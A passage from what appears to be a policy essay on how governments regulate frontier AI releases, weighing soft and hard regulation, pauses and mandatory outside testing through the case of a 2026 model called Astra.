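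They distinguish four ways a state might manage this. It can encourage voluntary guidelines (soft regulation), impose binding rules with penalties (hard regulation), pool its own capacity with that of private experts, or build enough capacity of its own to do without them. The June order is soft regulation. Objective control comes closest to hard regulation, and integration comes closest to pooling. An unequal dialogue would require the state to build at least some capacity of its own, so that someone could tell officials when an answer was poor.

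In their theory, rapid technological change pushes governments towards leaving experts alone, while rivalry with other powers pushes them towards control. When both are strong, the theory predicts hard regulation. The United States in 2026 arguably faced both, yet the rules for Astra were voluntary. This may be because the theory concerns military innovation and Astra was mainly a commercial product, or because the government feared slowing its own companies more than it feared their models. Washington's behaviour does fit the theory's prediction that no approach will satisfy a government for long. Within a few months, it had drafted a 90-day review, reduced it to 30 days, and imposed and then lifted export controls on a competitor's model.

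Control over a release could reduce expertise. For example, researchers who dislike the rules can leave for a company or country with lighter ones and take their knowledge with them. The evidence for this from Astra is indirect.

Control may also make experts less candid. OpenAI declared the Critical level on its own evidence, while an outside tester had found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If that declaration had given an official the power to block a valuable product, the company would have had a reason to test less thoroughly or interpret the results more favorably. GovAI's analysts saw the same incentive in Anthropic's old safety policy. If companies acted on it, the public authority would have more power over releases but less accurate information about them.

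The trade-off is steeper for some kinds of control than for others. OpenAI's two-week pause restricted its researchers, but the company used it to strengthen its security and alignment training, and Astra performed better than its predecessor in most of the published safety tests. It is uncertain how much the pause contributed, since OpenAI also credits work that began much earlier. Giving the UK institute another month would have taken time and reduced OpenAI's revenue, but everyone would have learned more about the model.

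Controls that punish a laboratory for an honest finding are the most likely to damage expertise. A fixed period of outside testing for every frontier model would avoid some of that damage, because a company could not shorten the wait by reporting a lower level of danger. However, it would also delay harmless models. An official would still need the power to extend the period when the tests went badly, and that power would bring back some of the incentive to hide bad results.
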